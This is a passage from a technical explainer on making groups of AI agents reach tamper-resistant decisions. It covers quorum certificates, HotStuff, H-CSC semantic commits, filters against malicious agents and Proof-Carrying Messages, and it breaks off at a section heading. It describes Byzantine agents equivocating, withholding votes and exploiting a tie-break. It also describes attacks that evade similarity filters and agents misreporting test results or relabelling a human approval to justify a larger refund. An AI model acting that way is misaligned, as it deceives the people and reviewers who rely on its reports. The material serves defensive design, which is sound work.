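- All three favour approval, but B has crashed. A and D must decide without B, because the protocol has to survive one fault. They must approve, since B may be alive and merely slow, and three honest reviewers who all favour approval have to approve.
- All three favour rejection, but A has crashed. B and D must decide without A, and they reject.
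- A favours approval, B favours rejection, and D is Byzantine. The network delays every message between A and B. D treats A exactly as it did in the first situation and B exactly as it did in the second.

In the third situation, neither A nor B can tell that the other is alive, so A approves and B rejects. D's signatures on contradictory messages would expose D, but A and B can't compare them until after they have decided. The same argument rules out any group of 3f or fewer agents, because it can be divided into three parts of at most f agents each.

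Dwork and colleagues require that two honest agents never decide differently, however badly the network behaves, but the agents need to reach a decision only once messages start arriving in time. With a protocol of this kind, an attacker who delays messages can postpone a release but can't cause two contradictory ones.

### Why two quorums share an honest agent

A quorum is the number of matching votes that settles a decision. Let n be the number of agents and q the quorum. Up to f agents may never answer, so a protocol that waits for more than n − f votes could wait forever:

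q ≤ n − f

Two quorums that each contain q of the n agents must have at least 2q − n members in common. If the overlap could be as small as f, it might consist entirely of Byzantine agents, which can sign anything. It must therefore contain at least one more:

2q − n ≥ f + 1

Putting the largest permitted q into the second condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 agents the quorum is 2f + 1, and two quorums share at least

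2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

agents, of which at least one is honest.

For A, B, C and D, f is 1, the quorum is 3, and any two quorums share at least two reviewers. If A, B and D had signed a valid approval and B, C and D had signed a valid rejection in the same round, B and D would have signed both. A faulty D might do that, but B's runtime won't sign two different votes in a round, so the two sets can't both exist unless B is also faulty.

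D can still send contradictory votes. Suppose the company has one gate in Europe and another in America. A and B approve version 7.3, C rejects it, and D sends a signed approval to the European gate and a signed rejection to the American one. The European gate has three approvals and publishes. The American gate has two approvals and two rejections, so it can't reach a decision. When the European gate forwards its three approvals, the American gate verifies them and publishes too. It now also has both of D's votes, which it can pass to the registrar.

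Each side needs two honest votes besides D's, so D would need four honest reviewers to complete both, but there are only three.

The quorum depends on the size of the committee. If the registrar adds a fifth reviewer, E, R needs four matching votes instead of three. With a quorum of three, A, B and D could approve while C, D and E reject, because D is the only reviewer in both groups and can sign both an approval and a rejection.

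If only R's gate counted votes and nobody could corrupt it, D would gain nothing by equivocating. Two honest reviewers who agreed could then outvote D, so a committee of three would be enough. The fourth reviewer is needed because there are several vote counters, and they can't always reach one another.

### What a quorum certificate proves

A quorum certificate is a set of valid signatures from enough distinct agents on the same proposal. *HotStuff* (2018), which introduced the consensus protocol of that name, defines it as n − f votes for a leader's proposal. With four reviewers, that means three votes, the same quorum as above. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022), a review of such protocols, notes that HotStuff's safety doesn't depend on the network's timing, although its progress does.

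An auditor checks a certificate against the registrar's list for the time of the vote. Each signature must verify under a different reviewer's key, and all the votes must contain the same decision, round, proposal and choice. These checks establish that three enrolled keys signed an approval of these exact bytes. If at most one reviewer is Byzantine, at least two honest reviewers approved the update, and nobody can produce a certificate rejecting it in the same round. Unlike a Dolev-Strong chain, the certificate gives the same assurance whenever the auditor receives it.

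The certificate depends on an assumed limit on the number of Byzantine reviewers, but it doesn't prove that the limit held. If two contradictory certificates ever appear for the same round, the limit was exceeded, and the signatures identify at least two reviewers who voted both ways.

Three approvals also don't mean that everyone agreed. D or an honest C may have objected, and whoever assembled the certificate could have left the objection out. For an auditor to see dissent, R has to keep every vote it receives. A certificate also doesn't show that the update is safe, so a company that expects honest reviewers to share mistakes may want a different threshold. Finally, the votes must be on one fixed proposal, so reviewers who answer in their own words would first have to agree on which answers count as the same.

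Someone who only wants to know the outcome doesn't need the certificate. HotStuff's clients wait for matching responses from f + 1 agents, because at least one of them is honest. Matching responses from two reviewers are therefore enough to learn what the committee decided, although making the decision takes three.

### When the votes fall short

R may receive two approvals, one rejection and no vote from the fourth reviewer. It then has no certificate for either choice, so it should not publish the update, but it also can't claim that the committee rejected it. Nor can R prove to an auditor that the fourth reviewer failed to vote, because a network failure may have kept the vote from arriving.

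Consensus protocols for databases deal with this by starting another round. It doesn't matter which transaction comes first, so the computers can vote for whatever the next leader proposes. Reviewers should not approve an update just to finish the vote, because they would no longer be reviewing it. If A and B keep approving while C keeps rejecting, R should refer the matter to a person. The system then does not guarantee termination, which is acceptable when leaving the old version in place does little harm. Urgent security fixes are harder, so the company should decide beforehand who can authorise them.

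A second round also allows an attack that the overlap argument doesn't rule out. Suppose that in round 1, A and B approve, C rejects, and D signs an approval but doesn't send it. R sees only two approvals and starts round 2. A then finds a flaw, and A, B and C all reject. D now combines its withheld approval with A's and B's approvals from round 1 and sends the resulting certificate to the American gate. Both choices then have valid certificates, even though no honest reviewer voted twice in one round.

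With one gate, R avoids this by accepting votes only for the open round. Several gates need another phase of voting. After three reviewers have approved, each reviewer that receives their certificate signs a statement confirming receipt, and a gate publishes only when it has three such statements. At least two come from honest reviewers. A new round can begin only after three reviewers report the latest certificate they have and stop signing anything for the old round. Any three of the four reviewers must include at least one of those two honest ones, who will report the earlier approval, and the new round has to respect it. D's hidden certificate is useless because the honest reviewers have moved to the new round and won't sign the statements needed to publish.

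HotStuff has three such phases, called prepare, pre-commit and commit. The extra phase lets a new leader proceed as soon as it hears from 2f + 1 agents, without waiting for the longest possible delay. Once a release has passed the final phase, A can't undo it by changing its vote. Withdrawing the update requires a new decision with its own certificate.

### Making an action wait for a certificate

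R's gate already blocks publication without enough valid votes, and it can also require a certificate. Customers' devices can then repeat the check before installing the update. An attacker who steals the publishing credential or takes over the gate can still upload a file, but the devices will reject it. Each device needs a trusted way to get the reviewers' current public keys, and the company must remove any older installation route that works without a certificate.

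With a threshold signature, each reviewer has a share of a signing key, and any three of them can combine their partial signatures into one short signature. A device then needs only one public key to check it, and no single machine has the whole private key. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024), a survey, describes how HotStuff uses threshold signatures to reduce the number of signatures that agents have to exchange. The combined signature usually doesn't reveal who signed, so R should also keep the separate votes for the auditor.

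Some actions do harm if repeated. Installing the same update twice changes little, but an agent that presents one certificate twice might get a $120 refund paid twice. The gate that pays refunds must therefore record which decisions it has already carried out, in storage that a restart doesn't erase.

### How a binding commitment changes incentives

Making an action wait for signatures also changes what an agent risks by agreeing to it. For example, one agent might run a shop's website and another its warehouse, and both would benefit from moving to a new data format. If only one moves, its orders fail. Keeping the old format is safe whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

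Suppose an agent gets 4 if both agents move to a new format, 3 if it keeps the old one, and 0 if it moves alone. An agent that thinks the other has a 70% chance of moving expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from moving. That is less than 3, so it keeps the old format. The other agent may do the same, although both would prefer to move together.

Now suppose that code controls the change, moving both agents to the new format if both have signed a commitment and otherwise leaving both on the old one. An agent that commits gets 4 if the other also commits and 3 if it doesn't, while an agent that refuses always gets 3. Committing therefore "weakly dominates" refusing, which in game theory means that it is never worse and sometimes better.

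Ondras proves in *Lean-Verified Handshake* that if every agent must act through a wrapper that makes its declared choice binding, then declaring "cooperate" weakly dominates declaring "defect" in any two-player game whose payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. The result also covers games of this type with more players. Mutual refusal can still be stable, because neither agent gains by committing alone, but mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome that no other outcome improves on. Ondras wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

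The proof assumes a trusted oracle, a component that truthfully reports what each agent declared. Ondras states this condition explicitly and gives one example that meets it and one that doesn't. Ondras only sketches hardware attestation and identity credentials, which might make an oracle trustworthy in practice. The computer-checked proof therefore covers the reasoning about the game but not the security of a real deployment. Signed commitments could serve part of the oracle's function, although the shop would need both agents' signatures, not a quorum.

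The wrapper is a poor fit for R's reviewers. The website and warehouse agents already know which outcome is best and lack only confidence in each other, whereas the reviewers have to find out whether the update is good. The company wouldn't want approval to be a reviewer's best choice regardless of what the reviewer finds. The payoffs also don't restrain a Byzantine agent, which may prefer that the change fail and can block it by refusing to sign.

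### Why ordinary code should run the protocol

These protocols don't require a language model once the reviewers have reached their verdicts. Developers might still want the agents to settle the result through discussion, since they already communicate that way. Two studies tested how well this works on a very simple task.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop or after 50 rounds. The result counted as a valid consensus if all the honest agents had the same number and one of them had started with it.

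The researchers ran 600 games without malicious agents, using groups of 4, 8 and 16, and only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B, the larger of two open-weight models, succeeded in 67.4% of games, and Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Removing a warning that malicious agents might be present raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved the time the groups took to converge.

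Most failures were timeouts. Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones sharply reduced success, but most failures were still timeouts, and the group rarely stopped on an invalid result. For R, a stalled vote is safer than a false one, but operators would be tempted to bypass a review that regularly stalled. The malicious agents were weaker than D because they had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't equivocate. With up to three of them, the group still satisfied n ≥ 3f + 1.

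Without malicious agents, ordinary code would win this game every time. Each runtime sends its agent's starting number to the others, and they all pick the smallest. They finish in one round because the simulated network delivers every message.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a similar game with fifteen honest agents, a smaller model (Llama 3.2 3B) and an easier goal, since the honest agents only had to finish with the same number. Some malicious agents pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down. The researchers then added code that sorts the proposals and removes the f highest and f lowest before the model reads them. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

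| Temperature | No malicious agents, no filter | Two malicious, without → with filter | Four malicious, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% → 100% | 30% → 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, so the differences between temperatures mean little, but the filter's effect is too large and consistent to dismiss. In another test without the filter, the success rate with two malicious agents was 40%, 70% and 20% at limits of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, which looks like noise. With six or nine malicious agents, more rounds didn't help.

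However, the malicious agents proposed extreme numbers, which are exactly what the filter removes, and nobody had told them about the filter. This probably explains why it kept working with more malicious agents than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. On a network where each agent heard from only some of the others, the honest agents did well without the filter, and adding it helped little.

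In a test with no malicious agents, a filter that removed the six highest and six lowest proposals still raised agreement from 60% to 100%. The filter had no attackers to exclude, so it must have helped by leaving each model only a few similar numbers to choose from. If all the agents receive the same list, code could take the median instead of asking each model for a number. In a vote between "approve" and "reject", the median is the majority choice.

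The three models in these studies are small, and leading models might agree on a number every time. Even then, R would have only a success rate measured against the attacks someone had tried. The quorum rule prevents contradictory certificates in one round no matter what a single Byzantine reviewer does, and the code that enforces it is short enough for a person to check.

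## Certifying agreement when agents word their answers differently

A quorum certificate needs signatures on identical bytes. This is easy to achieve when reviewers choose between "approve" and "reject", but some questions have no fixed options. Suppose version 7.3 miscalculates refunds, and the company asks the four reviewers for the cause so that R can notify customers. A writes "the app rounds refunds above $1,000 twice". B writes "any refund over $1,000 gets a second rounding". C describes the same fault in a third way. The three agree, but their sentences have different hashes, so their valid signatures can't be combined into a quorum certificate.

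The reviewers can vote on one text, fill in a form that encodes equal answers as identical bytes, or use a fixed calculation to test whether their answers are close in meaning. These options are better than having R ask a language model whether the answers mean the same thing, because an injection in any answer could steer the model's result.

### Voting on one text

In the simplest design, A drafts the notice and the others vote on its hash, as they did with the software update.

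*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. One agent proposes a change by writing an "execution contract", which lists the resources to change, the operations to perform and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. Each reviewing agent signs a record much like B's vote on version 7.3, with hashes of the contract and the evidence, and adds its reasons. The reviewers can give different reasons because only the hashes have to match.

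The drawback is that whoever writes the draft shapes the answer. If A writes that the fault affects "all refunds", B may recognise the fault, overlook the word "all" and approve. If only C has noticed that the fault also affects discounts, C can't add this to the draft. It has to reject the text and explain why. Everyone must then vote on the new version, as they must after any change, even a corrected comma.

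### Filling in a form

R can instead give every reviewer the same form:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Component | refunds |
| Fault | double-rounding |
| Applies above | 1000 |
| Currency | USD |

If each runtime writes the fields in the same order and format, A, B and C produce identical bytes. They can do this without seeing one another's answers, so no agent's draft influences the others.

The form works only if each field restricts what a reviewer can enter. If "fault" accepts any text, reviewers can still word the same answer differently, so the field needs a list of permitted values. One of them should be "none of these", or a reviewer that finds an unlisted fault will have to choose a wrong answer. The form should also omit anything on which the reviewers don't need to agree. If it asks for confidence to two decimal places, reviewers with confidences of 0.844 and 0.846 will produce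 different hashes.

Xu and colleagues use a canonical form with five fields: verdict, confidence, evidence, rationale and main claim. Their software converts the verdict to lower case, rounds the confidence, sorts the evidence identifiers and removes extra spaces. It rejects any answer with a missing field. But the rationale and the main claim remain free text, so two agents with the same verdict usually produce different bytes. The form ensures only that every runtime processes a given answer in the same way.

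A canonical form can only reveal agreement that already exists. Berdoz and colleagues tested agents that only had to settle on a number, which is easy to write in a standard way, and most of the games still failed.

### How H-CSC certifies meaning

Xu and colleagues wanted a certificate that covered the agents' reasons as well as their verdict. Their protocol, Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment (H-CSC), uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows pointing in similar directions, so the angle between two arrows measures how much the texts differ in meaning.

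In the main experiment, ten agents built on GPT-4o-mini checked claims about climate change against a set of evidence. Each answered "support", "refute" or "insufficient" and explained why. Two of the ten were Byzantine, so f = 2 and a certificate needed 2f + 1 = 5 signatures. A round works as follows.

1. A broadcast protocol gives every honest agent the same set of at least eight answers.
2. Each runtime groups the answers by verdict and selects the largest group. If groups tie, "support" beats "refute" and "refute" beats "insufficient". If the selected group has fewer than five answers, the round aborts.
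3. Within that group, the runtime looks for a core of at least five answers whose embeddings all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37°) of one member's.
4. If it finds a core, it computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the core's embeddings. It rounds this point and hashes it together with the verdict. This is a semantic commit.
5. If it finds no core but the verdict leads by at least one vote, it hashes only the verdict and the vote counts. This is a verdict commit. Without such a lead, the round aborts.
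6. Members of the core, or of the whole group for a verdict commit, sign the hash. If fewer than five valid signatures arrive, the round aborts.

The two hashes are

h_semantic = H("semantic_commit" ‖ y ‖ p ‖ r ‖ v)

h_verdict = H("verdict_commit" ‖ counts ‖ p ‖ r)

where y is the rounded median, p is a hash of the protocol's settings, r is the round and v is the verdict. "Counts" includes the verdict, its number of votes and its lead. Both kinds of commit carry a certificate of the same size, and the words at the start of each hash prevent anyone from passing one off as the other.

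Across 50 claims, 74% of rounds ended in a semantic commit, 16% in a verdict commit and 10% in an abort. When the Byzantine agents could read the honest answers first, the figures were 72%, 20% and 8%. The experiments used simulated signatures, so they tested the decision rules but not the cryptography.

H-CSC requires five of the ten agents to sign a certificate. Two groups of five may have no member in common, so H-CSC can't rely on overlapping quorums to prevent contradictory certificates. It prevents them by having all honest agents receive the same answers, perform the same calculation and sign only its result. Any five signers include at least three honest ones, so no certificate can form for a different result.

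This argument fails if the calculation gives even slightly different results on different machines. When Xu and colleagues encoded their texts a second time, some numbers differed by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding usually removes such small differences, but not when a number lies close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. Suppose two runtimes' values for the k-th number differ by δ_k, and both round to the nearest multiple of η. If the values fall at random between multiples, the chance that every number rounds the same way is

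∏_k (1 − δ_k/η)

H-CSC rounds to multiples of η = 10⁻⁶. For embeddings of 768 numbers that differ by 10⁻⁸ on average, the researchers estimate a 0.05% chance that the hashes match. Their stored embeddings have only 512 numbers, which raises the chance to just 0.6%. Rounding to multiples of 0.01 would raise it to about 97%, but could shift the median by a fifth of the permitted angle.

A simpler remedy than coarser rounding would be for one agent to compute the median and the others to sign its exact bytes after checking that their own results were very close to it. The agents would then be voting on a fixed proposal again.

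### Why certifying meaning covers no extra cases

Xu and colleagues prove that similar reasons can't justify a certificate when the vote is too close to settle the matter. Their proof assumes that both methods must guarantee that the certified verdict is the most common one among the honest agents.

For a vote on labels alone, the guarantee requires a lead greater than f. With two Byzantine agents, a lead of three is enough, because even if both voted for the verdict, it would still lead by one without their votes. A lead of two could mean that the honest agents are tied.

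H-CSC's test of meaning gives the guarantee when the number of answers in the core, c, is greater than (n + f)/2. Everyone in the core voted for the same verdict, so at most n − c agents voted for any other. The lead is therefore at least

c − (n − c) = 2c − n > f

Any round that passes this test therefore also passes the test on labels. With ten agents, the core needs at least seven answers, so other verdicts get at most three votes and the lead is at least four. The reverse doesn't hold, because a split of six, three and one has a lead of three, which is enough for a verdict commit, but can't contain a core of seven.

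The proof doesn't depend on the encoder, so a better encoder wouldn't change the result. Similar reasons can't prove that a vote is honest, because a Byzantine agent can copy an honest agent's reasons word for word.

Consistent with the proof, H-CSC and a certified majority vote committed on exactly the same claims in the experiment at this standard. Both committed on 72% of claims normally and 64% when the Byzantine agents read the honest answers first. Requiring a core of seven also reduced semantic commits from 74% of rounds to 34%.

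Matching reasons also did not make a verdict more likely to be right. At the original settings, semantic commits contradicted the benchmark's label 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for verdict commits. This gives no reason to trust semantic commits more, though with only eight verdict commits, it doesn't show that semantic commits are worse.

### How two agents captured a tie

H-CSC's original settings were looser than the guarantee requires. While auditing their results, Xu and colleagues found a round in which the looser settings had let the protocol certify the wrong verdict.

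Five of the eight honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". Both Byzantine agents answered "support", which made the vote 5–5, and the tie-break rule chose "support". The five "support" answers met the quorum, and all five embeddings were close enough to form a core, so H-CSC issued a semantic commit. The certificate was valid, but its verdict differed from both the honest majority's answer and the benchmark's label, which were "insufficient".

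The attackers would have needed a third agent to win outright. In this run they wrote their answers without seeing the honest agents' answers, so the tie happened by chance. But anyone can read the tie-break rule in the protocol's specification, so Byzantine agents that waited for the honest votes could create a tie deliberately.

This happened because the code required a lead of at least one vote before a verdict commit but not before a semantic commit, which it tried first. A four-line fix applies the requirement to both. The table shows the effects of different minimum leads over the 50 claims. A verdict counts as wrong if it was not the most common one among the honest agents.

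| Minimum lead | Rounds committed | Wrong verdicts | Rounds committed when attackers read first | Wrong verdicts when attackers read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for semantic commits (original) | 90% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| 1 (recommended fix) | 88% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 2 | 86% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 72% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

The recommended fix loses one round in 50, but it stops only exact ties. Suppose the honest agents split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute". Two Byzantine votes for "support" make it 5–4, which satisfies both the quorum and the minimum lead, so H-CSC can again certify the wrong verdict. Only a minimum lead of three rules this out, and at that setting H-CSC commits on the same rounds as a majority vote. The zeros in the table are weak evidence by themselves, because an error rate of nearly 6% could still produce no errors in 50 rounds.

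R's committee doesn't have this problem because three matching votes out of four always give a lead of at least two, which is greater than f = 1. The ten-agent committee was vulnerable because its quorum was only half its members. A quorum of seven would have prevented the capture without any check on the lead.

### Comparing meanings and comparing words

A Byzantine agent can also do harm without changing the verdict. D might agree that the app rounds refunds twice but write that this affects all refunds, not just those above $1,000. If D's version goes into the notice, the company will alarm customers who lost nothing.

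Xu and colleagues' first experiments couldn't test this because their attackers aimed for a different verdict from the honest majority. That usually put them in another group, where the embeddings made no difference. The researchers therefore created attackers that gave the majority's verdict and cited only real evidence. Some changed the scope of the conclusion, and others replaced the reasoning with an argument the evidence didn't support.

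In a pilot with ten claims, 70% to 100% of these answers entered the core, depending on the type of attack, and H-CSC committed every time with a corrupted answer in the core. This was partly because a shortcut in the code accepted a chain of answers if each was close to the next, even if the two ends were too far apart to meet the written rule. But many of the attacks would also have passed the written rule.

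The researchers then compared the embeddings with four other ways of spotting corrupted answers. The most successful was a lexical test, which looks only at words. It collects the words that appear in more than half of the other agents' answers. If V is that set and W is the set of words in the answer under test, the answer's suspicion score is

1 − |W ∩ V| / |W ∪ V|

An answer that uses exactly the common words scores 0, and one that uses none of them scores 1.

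The table gives each test's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The last column shows how many attacks each test catches if it may wrongly flag 5% of honest answers. The ranges include results for attackers told to imitate the honest agents' style.

| Test | AUROC, scope changed | AUROC, reasoning replaced | Attacks caught |
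|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between embeddings | 0.621–0.631 | 0.724–0.744 | 0–8% |
| Words in common | 0.865–0.900 | 0.963–0.982 | 38–80% |
| Cited evidence in common | 0.565–0.569 | 0.552–0.614 | 0% |
| GPT-4o judging whether the evidence supports the answer | 0.775–0.807 | 0.859–0.877 | 10–50% |
| A smaller model looking for contradictions with the evidence | 0.654 | 0.651 | 5–25% |

The first three rows cover 50 claims, 200 attacks and 400 honest answers. The last two cover only ten claims.

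Xu and colleagues explain that developers train sentence encoders to ignore differences in wording, while these attacks keep the topic and tone but change a few important words. An encoder may therefore treat "some refunds" and "all refunds" as nearly the same. Comparing the cited evidence also fails, because the attackers cited the same real evidence as everyone else.

The lexical test also gives identical results on every machine, which removes the rounding problem. But it compares only the words in the answers, not their meaning. "The rounding error caused the failed refund" and "the failed refund caused the rounding error" contain the same words, so an attacker can reverse the meaning without changing the score. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and did not test such an attacker. An unsupported claim would also pass the test if most of the agents made it.

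### Why a tighter format helps

The embeddings performed badly partly because honest agents explained themselves so differently. In the pilot, the median honest answer was 0.528 radians from the centre of the honest answers, and 10% were more than 0.992 radians away. The median attack was between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away, depending on its type. A limit that accepted 90% of the honest answers would therefore also have accepted the median attack of every type. H-CSC's limit of 0.65 radians already excluded many honest answers.

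The evidence from Xu and colleagues supports a conclusion only about embeddings of free text. At one point they conclude more broadly that no filter based on meaning could work on agents this varied, even one that used a leading model as a judge, but their GPT-4o judge caught up to half of the attacks.

They then varied the answer format on eight claims while keeping the evidence, model and encoder the same. The table gives distances in radians from the centre of the honest answers.

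| Answer format | Median honest answer | 90% of honest answers within | Median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 words of prose | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields, no prose | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Up to six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

With prose, the typical attack was no further out than the most unusual honest answers. Limiting answers to six words brought the honest answers closer together but hardly moved the attacks, so the typical attack was then clearly further out. The improvement is smaller than the twentyfold fall in the median suggests, because the distance that includes 90% of honest answers fell by only about a third. At a 5% false-positive rate on honest answers, the embeddings still caught only half of the attacks. The test also used cruder attacks than the main comparison and covered only eight claims. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, since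 agents with fewer words have fewer ways to say the same thing.

At a median distance of 0.020, most honest answers are almost the same string. As the researchers point out, an ordinary string comparison would then be enough and the encoder unnecessary. R should therefore use fixed fields to ask for the cause of the fault, and count matching forms. Reviewers can attach signed explanations for people to read, but those don't need to match.

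### What the certified median offers an auditor

H-CSC can't certify more rounds than a majority vote at the same standard, so any advantage must come from what it records. An auditor who has the signed answers can compute the median from them, so the recorded median is useful only if the company has deleted the answers, perhaps for privacy, and someone later makes a claim about what the committee concluded.

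Xu and colleagues tested this with 350 statements about past decisions, of which 150 were faithful and 200 had altered scope or replaced reasoning. Using only the recorded median, the auditor distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.741, and caught 21% of the altered statements when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the faithful ones. A hash of the original answers gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because even a faithful paraphrase has a different hash. The median detected replaced reasoning (0.770) better than altered scope (0.617), so it would probably miss the change from "refunds above $1,000" to "all refunds".

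A compact record of the words in the answers scored only 0.642, although comparing words had worked best during the vote. This is probably because the faithful paraphrases were written to avoid the committee's wording. Comparing words is therefore a poor test when honest agents are likely to word their answers differently.

R's company would be better off asking the reviewers to approve a short summary without private details, and keeping that summary. An auditor can read it and see directly whether it says "all refunds".

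### Agreement through repeated prompting

Another approach is to keep showing the agents one another's answers until they converge. *A Hashgraph-Inspired Consensus Mechanism for Reliable Multi-Model Reasoning* (Ogunsina and Ogunsina, 2025) proposes this for models from different companies, based on Hashgraph, a consensus protocol for distributed ledgers.

In Hashgraph, computers repeatedly share the information they have, along with a record of which computer sent it to which. Once they have the same history, each can calculate how the others would vote, so they don't need to send votes. This method, called virtual voting, tolerates faults in up to a third of the computers.

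In the adapted version, a central program sends the question to every model and collects the answers. It then shows each model the others' answers and prompts it to revise its own. The program repeats this step until the answers match or are similar enough, then returns one of them. If they don't converge within a set number of rounds, it can return the most common answer instead.

The paper's abstract says that theoretical analysis shows the mechanism keeps Hashgraph's consistency, fairness and fault tolerance. But the paper argues this only by analogy, and later acknowledges that it has no formal proof of convergence. The analogy doesn't hold for voting. Hashgraph's computers reach the same result because they apply the same fixed rule to the same history. In the paper's mechanism, the rule is a prompt, and two models can respond differently to the same prompt.

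The design also omits Hashgraph's cryptographic hashes and has no signatures. Whoever controls the central program could change any model's answer before the others see it. Even the original protocol guarantees only that computers agree on the order of transactions, so it does not support the paper's claim that the models would converge on the truth.

The paper proposes measuring accuracy, invented facts, the number of rounds and resistance to malicious models, but reports no experiments. In its main example, which is hypothetical, three models name Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a fourth changes its answer from Sydney after seeing theirs. Ogunsina and Ogunsina note that a majority vote would have given Canberra without the extra round.

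They hope to do better than a majority vote when only one model knows an important fact. But they count the process as successful whether the other models adopt the fact or the model that knows it drops it. In Cui and Du's debate experiment, honest agents gave up correct answers after reading false ones, which suggests that the second outcome is a real danger.

The program also has to decide when differently worded answers are equivalent, and the paper suggests exact matching, text similarity, embeddings or another model. Exact matching would be safe but might never find a match, and the other methods bring back the problems that Xu and colleagues measured. R could still use repeated prompting to help the reviewers draft the notice, and they could then vote on it.

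## Attaching evidence to what an agent claims

Three valid votes may all rest on one test report. The hash in B's vote identifies that report but doesn't show that it is true. If D runs the tests, sees three failures and writes "all tests passed", A, B and C may all approve the update because of that report. D may not be malicious, because models sometimes misread a failed run or report a run that never happened.

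R therefore needs a record of the test run from a source other than the agent reporting it. Ghosh designed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the protocol behind the refund example, to supply such records.

### Records that the agent cannot write

PCM puts a separate service, called the attesting signer, between an agent and its tools. The agent submits each tool call to the signer, which allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and then logs the decision. The agent can't write to the log and never holds a signing key.

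If the agent runs the tests itself, the signer logs the result as the agent's own report. If a separate program, the executor, runs them and reports over its own authenticated channel, the signer logs the result as attested. The signer chooses the label based on which connection delivered the result, so an agent can't change it by writing "attested" in its report.

The log is a Merkle tree, the structure that Certificate Transparency uses to open website certificates to public audit. The signer hashes each record to make a leaf, then hashes neighbouring values together in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four records with leaves ℓ₀ to ℓ₃,

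root = H(1 ‖ H(1 ‖ ℓ₀ ‖ ℓ₁) ‖ H(1 ‖ ℓ₂ ‖ ℓ₃))

Each leaf is ℓ_i = H(0 ‖ h_i), where h_i is the hash of record i. The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The signer then creates a checkpoint by signing the root together with the number of records.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For the third record, an agent supplies the record and two hashes, ℓ₃ and H(1 ‖ ℓ₀ ‖ ℓ₁). The receiver computes ℓ₂ from the record, combines it with the two hashes, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a log of n records, or 20 for a million records, and the receiver doesn't have to see the other records.

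Changing or deleting an old record changes the root. A dishonest signer could still show R one history and an auditor another, so PCM allows for witnesses. These are independent parties that co-sign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every checkpoint they have seen. They don't check whether the log's records are true.

### The refund request, step by step

The service agent asks the payments agent for the $120 refund. It claims that the tests passed and that a person named Alice approved the refund.

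1. The service agent asks the signer for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81. The signer shows Alice these exact terms, and she approves. The signer logs its question and her answer, then signs a grant that expires after an hour.
2. The service agent asks to run the refund tests. The signer logs its decision, the executor runs the tests, and the signer logs the executor's result.
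3. The service agent writes its message. To each claim it attaches the supporting log records, their inclusion proofs and a recent checkpoint.
4. The signer confirms that the agent making the request is the sender named in the message. It adds the time and a random value that prevents replay, and signs everything, including the evidence.
5. The payments agent's runtime checks the signature, the replay protection and the terms of the grant. It then recomputes the hashes, confirms that the records come from the sender's own session, and checks that they show what each claim states.

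The runtime needs only the signer's public key for this, so it can work offline. It marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is unproven if it has no evidence or only the agent's own report, and failed if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't verify. If the service agent left out the test records, the payments agent could still verify that Alice had authorised the refund, but the claim about the tests would be unproven. In a demonstration, the receiver rejected a request for $500 because it exceeded the grant, and a message in which someone had changed one record's hash.

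### Matching a record to a claim

A claim can be false even when the record attached to it is genuine. The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so an executor that logs accurately would still record a success when tests fail. PCM therefore rejects any claim about a command that isn't a single plain test command.

Approvals are harder because agents name their own tool calls. An agent could label a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval as permission for the refund. PCM requires three linked records: the call, the signer's question to Alice, and her answer. An earlier version left the receiver to compare what Alice had approved with what the sender was requesting. In testing, a receiver that relied on the overall result accepted her approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. Ghosh then made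 the comparison part of the protocol.

PCM covers only four kinds of claim: a test command passed, a person approved something, the agent reached a network address, or the agent wrote a file. "The update is safe" is a judgement, so no log can record it as an event. PCM also can't prove "nobody objected", because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

The current test claim would not be enough for R, because PCM records that a command succeeded but not which version of the code it tested. D could therefore cite a genuine pass from version 7.2. Ghosh plans to have the executor record an identifier for the code, and R's operators could do this now by having their executor log the update's hash. They should also choose the test command in advance, because some commands succeed without running any tests.

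### How well PCM caught false claims

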